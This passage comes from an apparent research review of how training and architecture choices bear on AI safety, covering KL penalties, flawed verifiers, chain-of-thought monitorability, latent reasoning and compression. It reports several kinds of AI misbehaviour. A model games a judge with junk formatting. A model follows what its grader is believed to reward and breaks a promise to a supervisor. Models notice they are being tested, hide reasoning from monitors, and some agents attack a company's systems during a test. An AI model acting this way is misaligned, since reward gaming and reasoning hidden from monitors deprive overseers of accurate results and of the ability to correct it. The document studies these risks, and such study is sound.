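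Safety examples can also repair some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues added safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. The fine-tuned Llama 3 complied with 59.23% of harmful prompts on average when they picked the examples at random, and 13.70% when they picked examples that covered requests the model was bad at refusing. Qi and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless fine-tuning raised its rate of highly harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%, and mixing in 500 safety examples lowered it only to 19.7%.

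All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the studies measured only whether the models refused harmful requests. A developer that controls the whole pipeline can also do safety training last, or include safety examples in every stage. The finding applies most directly when someone keeps training a model after its safety training, using a score that does not include safety.

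### The KL penalty and its optimum

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on its own answers. If the grader that scores those answers has a flaw the model can exploit, training can reinforce the exploit. A common defense is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before RL began. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

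For a single prompt, let π(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β is a hyperparameter that sets the price of moving away.

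This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective turns it into

β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to add up to 1.

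Suppose there are only two possible answers, an honest solution and an exploit. The reference model chooses the exploit 1% of the time, so the odds of the exploit start at 1 to 99. If a flawed grader gives the exploit 0.5 more reward, RL multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Final probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
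| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The grader has the same flaw in every row, but β determines whether the exploit is rare or the model's usual behavior. An engineer who halves β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the exploit more than five times as common. The flaw is still necessary, because with a fair grader the reward advantage would be zero or negative, and no value of β would make the exploit more common.

Some changes weaken the penalty without altering β. One is a *reference reset*, in which the training program replaces the reference model with the current model partway through the run. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* that if each round reaches its optimum, several rounds give the same result as one round with β divided by the number of rounds. In the two-answer example with β = 0.2, the first round raises the exploit's probability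 to 11%. After a reset, a second round raises it to 60%, the same as one round with β = 0.1, although the configuration file still has β = 0.2.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real runs may end up elsewhere. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize forum posts, resets worked better than any fixed value of β. The formula alone does not explain this, so the path the optimizer takes evidently matters too. With a language model of a billion weights, summaries from a run with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a run with an ordinary fixed penalty.

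### Graders that accept wrong answers

In many RL tasks, a program called a verifier checks the final answer and can only accept or reject it. If the verifier accepts both the correct answer and a wrong one, they get the same reward. The same formula then implies that the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever β is. RL would make both accepted answers more common and the rejected answers less common.

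Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether training behaves like such a filter. They used a Transformer with about 100,000 weights and 64 one-digit multiplication problems. Each problem had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the model's exact probabilities at every step. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

The main variable, u, is the fraction of problems on which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer. At u = 1/64, the verifier accepts a different wrong answer on each problem, while at u = 1 it accepts a single wrong answer, such as 97, on all of them. It makes the same number of mistakes in both cases.

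Before RL, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training with Adam, 2.5% were wrong at u = 1/64 and 16% at u = 1, and the model's true accuracy was 97% and 84%, respectively. The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When the verifier accepts the answer 97 on one problem, the update makes 97 a little more likely on the others as well. Updates from the other 63 problems push that probability back down if the verifier rejects 97 on them, but not if it accepts 97 on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the results no longer depended on u.

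The learning rate then determined how bad the result was. At u = 1, three of the five learning rates led to practically the same verifier reward. At the lowest of the three, 0.001, the share of accepted answers that were wrong did not clearly change over training. At the next, 0.003, that share rose in all ten repetitions, by an average of 60 percentage points. Someone choosing between these two learning rates by reward would have had no reason to prefer 0.001.

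The optimizer also made a difference. With plain SGD, the model was 93% accurate at the lowest u and 0% at the highest, where every answer the grader accepted was wrong. But hacking increased with u under every optimizer tested, as long as training remained stable. The grader's pattern of mistakes made hacking possible, and the settings affected how much the model exploited it.

Li and colleagues also combined the two causes in one experiment. They gave the verifier both kinds of mistake, one wrong answer that it accepted on every problem and others that it accepted only on single problems. They tried two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the answer accepted on every problem led to higher true accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 38 points at 0.003. So a team that tests a repair to its verifier at a low learning rate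 could underestimate the repair's value.

A KL penalty can lower accuracy under these conditions, so it isn't always a safe default. At u = 1/64, ordinary training suppressed the wrong answers without help from the penalty. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the model back toward the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty lowers accuracy when unpenalized training would have ended with a better mix than the reference model's, and helps when it would have ended with a worse one. The engineer can't tell which case applies from the verifier's reward, because the verifier accepts both kinds of answer.

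The experiment was very different from training a frontier model. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers during earlier training, so the model never had to discover them, and each answer was only two digits long. They haven't measured u for a real language model and its verifier. But because they could calculate everything exactly, the experiment is unusually clear evidence that two runs can earn the same reward for very different reasons.

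### The same settings with a good and a bad grader

Ackermann and colleagues found a similar interaction in real, though small, language models when they compared the KL penalty with another defense, *gradient regularization*. A judge's mistakes are often narrow. For example, it may give a wrong answer a high score because of an odd arrangement of brackets, but give nearly identical wrong answers low scores. Around such an answer, a slight change in the weights changes the reward sharply. Gradient regularization therefore subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective, which steers training toward regions where the reward changes more gradually. Unlike the KL penalty, it does not penalize the model for moving away from the reference model.

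The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems. In some runs a program checked the final answer, and in others a small language model, given the correct answer, judged it. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true test accuracy, which was 37.5% before training.

| Training | Program checks the answer | Language model judges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.9% | 1.9% |
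| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The choice of setting made a difference of about 3 points when the program graded answers and 66 points when the language model judged them. In a smaller version of the unregularized run, the model filled its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge scored these highly, so its scores rose while true accuracy collapsed.

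These figures make it hard to blame the failure on the reward alone or the settings alone. Replacing the judge with a program would have prevented it, and gradient regularization would have mostly prevented it. Developers can rarely be sure that a grader has no flaws, especially for tasks without a single correct answer, so the settings are part of the protection in those tasks. This is true even if the flaw here was in the reward, as a defender of the low-risk assumption could fairly say.

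The first column also shows how a team could lose that protection without noticing. With a reliable grader, the KL penalty did not help the larger model, and it reduced the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-weight model from 52.1% to 44.2%. Anyone tuning for accuracy would remove it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. Dropping it may be sensible for those tasks, but it is dangerous for an engineer or an agent to copy the faster configuration into a run with a weaker grader.

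Average accuracy can also hide the effect. On a harder set of math problems graded by a program, the model trained without gradient regularization improved at every difficulty level for the first 250 steps. After that, it got slightly better at the easiest problems and worse at the hardest ones. The model trained with gradient regularization kept improving on the hardest problems for longer.

Gradient regularization appears to add little computing time. In one setup, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the extra calculation lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. However, if the judge is wrong over a broad, smooth range of answers, the method might steer the model toward the mistake. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists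 of discrete tokens.

### Effects on the reasoning text

Some RL settings affect what the model writes before its answer. The clearest case is in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of attempts. The program calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

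The original version of GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Suppose one attempt in a group of four is right and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Each token then receives a penalty of 0.0058 in a wrong attempt of 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Among correct attempts, short ones get more encouragement per token than long ones.

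The method thus discourages long wrong answers less than short wrong ones, even though the grader gave both the same score. Liu and colleagues criticized this length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

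This example is useful because the cause is easy to isolate. The bias toward long wrong answers comes from a single division in the training code, not from any reward, training example or written principle, and an engineer could easily add or remove that division for stability. Length is not itself an alignment property, though, and a longer wrong answer is not necessarily less honest.

The KL penalty may affect the reasoning text more seriously. Overseers who read a model's chain of thought need it to be in ordinary language, but in recent models it has begun to include seemingly nonsensical wording. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RL with verifiable rewards does not limit this drift, while fine-tuning on examples does. A fine-tuning example specifies every word, whereas a verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for any wording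 that leads to it.

In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when a model was learning reasoning tasks that were new to it, but not when RL only needed to bring out an ability the base model already had. Koller also proves that limiting the drift, for example with a KL penalty toward a reference model that writes ordinary English, limits the reward the model can expect to earn. An agent that looks for the highest reward would therefore have a reason to weaken the penalty, and could make the model harder to oversee without making its answers any worse. The proof does not establish how much reward is lost, and the loss could be small enough for a developer to accept.

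### Does more training make models seek reward?

The most worrying claim about RL is that it can teach a model to seek its grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an example from late in training. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

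*Reward-seeking*, in which a model considers what its grader will reward, is different from reward hacking. A model can exploit a faulty test out of habit without considering the grader, and a model that does consider the grader may behave well as long as good behavior earns rewards. A reward-seeking model can therefore be hard to tell apart from a well-intentioned one, because the two may act alike whenever somebody is grading them.

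To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of Python code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the style its graders reward, minus how often the second copy uses that same style. If the first copy used it in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 points. If both copies followed the leadership's preference instead, the gap would be negative.

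They applied the test to several stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Late in the run, even the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. Whether it broke the promise depended heavily on which set of documents it had trained on.

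The measure also gave the expected results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that something in the o3 run increased reward-seeking, but it does not identify a setting as the cause. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run. The number of training steps is a setting, but more steps also expose the model to more tasks and more grading. Their result would look the same whether the cause was the learning rate, the KL penalty, the choice of environments or flaws in the graders.

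A comparison between two open models comes closer to isolating the length of training. OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think used the same base model and the same data at every stage, but the second had about three more weeks of RL. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) found that the later model mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. This matters for oversight because earlier research found that such awareness makes models look safer in tests than they are. Bharadwaj and Kirk also traced the behavior through the whole training pipeline. It was rare in pretraining, at about 1%, rose with fine-tuning, collapsed when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with RL.

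Noticing a test differs from trying to please the grader, and the evidence for reward-seeking in Olmo is negative so far. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, in which the effect did not appear. This was a student project on a much less capable model, so it hardly refutes the original finding, but it does count against the idea that any ordinary RL run will produce reward-seeking. OpenAI and Olmo's developers used different environments, graders, settings and amounts of compute, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

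One candidate explanation is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simple mathematical model, proposed that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In its model, enough diversity could make reward-seeking dominant even if it started out very rare. A separate rough calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each one multiplies the odds of whatever strategy earned the reward by 1.01. If all the updates come from one environment, the odds of a habit that works only there grow about 21,000-fold, and so do the odds of a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each local habit gets 100 updates and its odds grow only 2.7-fold, while the general strategy works in all ten and its odds still grow 21,000-fold. The general strategy could therefore start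 thousands of times rarer than the local habits and still end up more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, offers a way to test such arguments with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and they checked it on different training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help settle which traits a variety of training environments favors. Seeking reward works in every environment, but so does being good at the tasks, which is why developers want variety.

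If more varied training does favor reward-seeking, engineering changes become harder to distinguish from changes to the rewards. An agent could spread the same computing budget over many more environments without altering the reward in any of them. Reviewers could check every new environment, find nothing wrong with its tests, and still approve a training mix that makes reward-seeking more likely. To detect this, they would have to measure the grader gap, or something like it, in the trained model.

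## Do architecture choices change how well a model can be understood and monitored?

Højmark and colleagues had to train two extra copies of a model to measure the grader gap. Overseers usually rely on methods that take less compute, mainly interpretability and reading the chain of thought. The architecture affects how well both work.

### Superposition

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, and the unit that produces one of these numbers is a *neuron*. A *feature* is a recognizable property of the input, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". A typical neuron responds to several unrelated features, so a person can't read the network just by checking which neurons are active. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons.

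Two neurons can store three features this way:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can detect A by reading neuron 1 and treating negative values as zero. It can detect B by adding −0.5 times neuron 1 to 0.87 times neuron 2, which gives about 1 for B and −0.5 for A or C. This works well when only one feature is present. If A and B occur together, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and both features appear at half strength. Most features are rare, so they seldom occur together, and the network gains more from the extra feature than it loses from the occasional error.

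Neuron 1 is harder to interpret because it responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 could mean either B or C. A large model has thousands of neurons per layer, and nobody has a list of the features.

### Designs that reduce superposition

How much features overlap depends partly on the *activation function*, the formula a layer applies to each neuron's raw value. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual formula with one they called SoLU:

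SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of raw values in a layer, and softmax converts them into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. If a layer has four neurons with raw values of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets a share of 0.87 and keeps a value of about 3.5, while the others shrink to 0.04. If all four have a value of 2, each gets a share of 0.25 and shrinks to 0.5. A feature spread evenly over many neurons is therefore weakened, which pushes training toward concentrating it in one.

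SoLU significantly increased the share of neurons that people could quickly match to a concept, in randomized tests where raters did not know which model a neuron came from. Performance fell little or not at all. However, Elhage and colleagues also found signs that SoLU made some features easier to read by hiding others, which became even harder to find. The share of readable neurons is thus a proxy metric too, and an agent that maximized it might hide the remaining features further.

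In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small Transformers on Python code. After every update, the training program set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had so few connections that the model could not easily spread a concept across many neurons.

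The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they deleted parts of the model until they had the smallest *circuit* that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string.

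Reading another circuit revealed a weakness that the task score had not. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close the list incorrectly. The same method also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

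Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. The method is also hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

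No developer would accept that penalty in a commercial model, so it would be unfair to call an engineering change risky merely because it leaves a model less readable than a sparse one. SoLU is a fairer test of the low-risk assumption because it had almost no penalty. If an agent replaced SoLU with a standard activation function to gain 1% in speed, the engineer would notice the speedup but wouldn't see that the model had become harder to interpret unless someone examined the neurons.

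### The effect of Adam on internal directions

The optimizer can also affect how readable a model is. In a Transformer, a list of numbers called the *residual stream* carries each token's representation from layer to layer, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In real models, some positions in this list stand out, which researchers call a *privileged basis*. In theory, no position should be special, because the layers read the list through weight matrices that could learn to read a rotated version equally well.

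In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out two possible causes, rounding errors and layer normalization (a step that rescales the list). They provisionally concluded that the cause was the Adam optimizer, because it scales the update separately for every weight. A later forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, followed up their suggestion to compare Adam with SGD.

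Rotating the axes shows why the two optimizers differ. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), which has length 5. SGD moves the weights directly against it. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0), and SGD still moves in the same direction. Sign descent, the simplified relative of Adam, uses only the signs of the gradient's components. With the original axes, it changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves slightly off the line of the gradient. With the rotated axes, it moves exactly along that line. Its path therefore depends on the choice of axes, and over many updates this can give the axes a meaning that the architecture did not give them.

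This side effect may be harmless or even useful, since positions that stand out could give an interpretability researcher a place to start. But nobody chose Adam for this reason, and another optimizer could remove the effect. Muon's updates do not depend on the choice of axes, so it should not favor particular positions through the weight matrices it trains. A team that switches to Muon for speed would be wise to recheck any interpretability tool that depends on individual positions.

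### Why Transformers write out their reasoning

Reading the chain of thought avoids the problem of superposition, because the model has already put its reasoning into words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They warned that changes in architecture could make the text useless for oversight.

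The warning follows from how a Transformer works. To produce one token, it passes information upward through its layers once. Later tokens can use what the layers computed for earlier tokens, but the information only moves to higher layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token of text. To solve a problem that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model must therefore write down some intermediate results.

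*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) made this argument measurable by defining *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between two points where people can read its output. Work done in parallel does not add to the depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, and then add the last two.

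For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Making the model 27 times larger thus increased its hidden depth only 2.6-fold. Changes to the design can have a much larger effect, as a simplified formula from Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* shows. For a standard Transformer, the formula puts depth at roughly

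layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(context length) + 17)

where width is the number of values in the hidden state and context length is the number of tokens the model can take in. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600.

| Change to this model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 8,600 |
| Double the context length | 8,700 |
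| Double the width | 9,000 |
| Run all the layers twice per token | 17,200 |
| Take 1,000 reasoning steps without text | 8,600,000 |

The last two changes have very different consequences from the first two, though in the code they may look like ordinary efficiency work. An engineer can calculate the depth from a design before training begins, so checking it for any architecture an agent proposes would take little work.

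Depth measures how much hidden sequential reasoning a design permits, which may be more than a trained model does. It doesn't measure whether the chain of thought is readable. By Redwood's definition, a model whose chain of thought drifts into nonsense during RL, as in Koller's experiments, still has low depth.

### Latent reasoning and looped models

The change with the largest effect in the table is *latent reasoning*, in which a model passes along its intermediate results as lists of numbers rather than text. The best-known design is Coconut, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2024. An ordinary model converts its final hidden state into a probability for each possible token, picks one, and feeds that token back in as input. Coconut instead feeds the final hidden state directly into the first layer as the next "thought", and can repeat this many times before it returns to text.

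A hidden state can carry much more information than a token. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. These are upper limits, and a model may use only a small part of the larger capacity. A text of 4,000 tokens could also carry as many bits as one hidden state, though more slowly.

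The loss of readability probably matters more than the number of bits. Tokens in a chain of thought tend to keep their ordinary meanings because pretraining taught the model to imitate human text. Coconut's hidden states aren't tied to human text in this way. Gradients also flow through them during training, so the optimizer can adjust them to suit the next step whether or not they represent anything a person could name. Interpretability researchers might still decode some of them, but superposition would make that difficult.

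A *looped Transformer*, also called a recurrent-depth model, is a less radical design. It runs the same block of layers several times before producing each token, with each pass refining the previous result. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. The added depth depends on the number of loops. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, so looping alone does not make a model unusually opaque.

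Looping saves memory because the passes share their weights, and it can save computing power too. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a 7.4-billion-weight model that gained depth during training and matched a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 with roughly 20 times less compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so other improvements may account for part of that gap. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) report a smaller gain from extra depth. They found a 1.6-fold gain in small training runs and project a 3.1-fold gain at much larger scales. They consider written reasoning an inefficient substitute for deeper networks.

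These gains are the compute multipliers that Cotra's estimate includes, and an agent searching for them has good reason to try looping. The agent in Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, would have no reason to stop adding loops while the loss kept falling.

### How much the written reasoning reveals

Changing the architecture weakens oversight only if the chain of thought is useful for oversight. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and *monitorable* if an overseer can use it to predict or detect what the model does. It can be monitorable without being completely faithful, because a model that leaves out half its reasoning may still mention the part that reveals it is cheating.

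*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only the model's actions. Frontier models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and longer chains of thought were usually more revealing. This is a problem for any efficiency measure that shortens the chain of thought, even if the remaining text is honest.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model leaves out a clue, writes it illegibly, or writes it clearly but the monitor misinterprets it. A better monitor may solve the third problem and perhaps the second, but it can't recover information the model never wrote down, which is the kind of loss hidden reasoning would cause. The paper also reports that training specifically for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already degraded. If the gains survive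 further training, which is still unknown, developers could repair some of the damage from engineering changes.

Changes other than architecture can also make models harder to monitor. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Reasoning without text improved with some architectural changes and with lower *perplexity* in the base model, which means better prediction of text. RL and training on model-written data could increase models' control over their chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

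The perplexity result counts against the low-risk assumption, because most pretraining engineering aims to lower perplexity. A change could work as intended, with no bug or unusual design, and still make the chain of thought less necessary to the model. But the result also weakens the case for treating architecture as a special danger, since better training data would presumably have a similar effect.

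### Recurrent depth in frontier models

By September 2026, OpenAI was using looping, or recurrent depth, in part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, according to Kahn (2026), *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 warning, said the computation in the company's most advanced models was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). If so, Astra is far from a model that takes a thousand hidden steps.

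Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, notes that Astra can do much more without a chain of thought and has much better control over what it writes in one. The cause is uncertain. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, while Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's later research found effects from both architecture and better pretraining, which supports a mixture of causes. Settling the question would require comparing two models that differ only in whether their layers loop.

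According to Kahn, many critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Once one company loops its layers, competitors may follow and add more loops. In November, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which runs a block of its layers twice. The company says this 750-billion-weight model is comparable to models of 2 to 3 trillion weights, but Maier (2026) notes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the release contains no benchmark scores for it.

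Other recent designs add hidden depth. Redwood Research says Kimi-K3 adds a moderate amount because it uses layers that carry a running state from token to token. It says the increase is large for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that refines a whole passage of text together with a hidden state. Researchers at Google DeepMind say they can often work out what DiffusionGemma's hidden states encode. Redwood doubts that interpreting hidden states can fully replace a readable chain of thought, especially in larger models.

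It is unclear how firmly developers have committed to keeping reasoning readable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports about Astra were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that strengthening it is a core research goal. He stated an intent but gave no maximum depth that an engineer or an agent could check a design against. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, he also wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, which would at least let outsiders see when that amount rises sharply.

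The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 shows why readable chains of thought matter. OpenAI's agents attacked the company's systems during a test, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

### Layers written by an agent

People created all of these designs, which either stayed fixed during training or changed on a schedule that people had chosen. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an AI agent redesigned a network during training. The agent read the network's internal state, diagnosed what the network was failing to learn, and changed the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture. It therefore controlled the data and objectives as well as the engineering, which the low-risk assumption treats as separate from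 both.

The agent's main architectural tool was the *code layer*, a small program that it wrote and inserted into the network. Gradient descent then trained the rest of the network, including how much to rely on each program. Older neural architecture search, by contrast, mostly chose among components that people had supplied.

One experiment used CLRS-Text, a set of problems based on classical algorithms. An ordinary Transformer learned to solve them at the sizes in its training data but failed at sizes in between, as if it could sort lists of 8 and 12 items but not 10. Training it for twice as long did not help, but code layers raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. Underspecification produces this kind of failure. Here an automated change to the architecture made the network more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so engineering by agents can have good effects outside the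 training data as well as bad ones.

In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model the agent worked on. Using a code layer that read its own hidden states, it raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, from 64% to 71%. Each competition has only a few dozen problems, so the gain is modest.

Code layers should be easier to read than learned weights. A program is short and explicit, and it applies the same rule to every input. A reviewer can inspect it line by line, test it separately and compare it with the previous version. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (2026) gives some support for this. Toumbourou had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier by writing code, without any training. The result consisted of recognizable techniques from before deep learning,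 and a network that Astra built to play Go looked similar.

But Claude built that classifier from scratch, to process images that people can see. A code layer inside a trained network works on hidden states. Suppose one contains the instruction "if value 812 is above 0.3, double value 97". Anyone can follow the instruction, but its purpose depends on what those two values represent, and because of superposition, each may represent several things. The rest of the network also keeps training around the program, so the meaning of value 812 could drift after a reviewer approves the code, even if the code doesn't change.

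doubleAI itself calls many of its code layers "alien". One computes gradients of the network's hidden representations while the network is processing an input, and uses them to correct the network's errors. A programmer could probably verify that the calculation is right. Predicting which errors it will correct on a new input, and what else it will change, is much harder.

Such a component is easier to test when a developer attaches it to a finished model than when it is trained as part of one. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes small modules that agents write and attach to a finished model whose weights stay frozen. The model is unchanged until a module switches on, so a team can log each activation, compare the model's behavior with and without the module, and remove it cleanly. Removing a code layer that was trained as part of a network is a poorer test, because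 the surrounding weights have come to depend on it.

Even a perfectly readable program can make the rest of the model harder to oversee. DeepSeek's layer works directly on hidden states, so its contribution to a solution may not appear in the chain of thought. Someone reading the chain of thought might see a correct answer but not the step that made it correct.

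## Do compression and other efficiency measures change a model's behavior?

Compression usually comes last, so its side effects can reach users without first going through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing. Defenders of the low-risk assumption can cite those stages as a safeguard against side effects of pretraining, but not of compression. Ferrara (2026) notes in *QuantiBias* that developers run their release evaluations on the full-precision model, so the version a user downloads is often not the one they tested.

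### How compression works

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. The list can hold 65,536 values at 16 bits per weight, 256 at 8 bits, and 16 at 4 bits. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits.

Suppose a small part of a model adds up four weights, and the model refuses a request if the total is positive. A simple compression method spaces the allowed weight values evenly, up to the size of the largest weight.

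| Precision | Gap between values | Stored weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.70, −0.36, 0.14, −0.46 | 0.02 |
| 8 bits | 0.0055 | 0.700, −0.358, 0.138, −0.457 | 0.02 |
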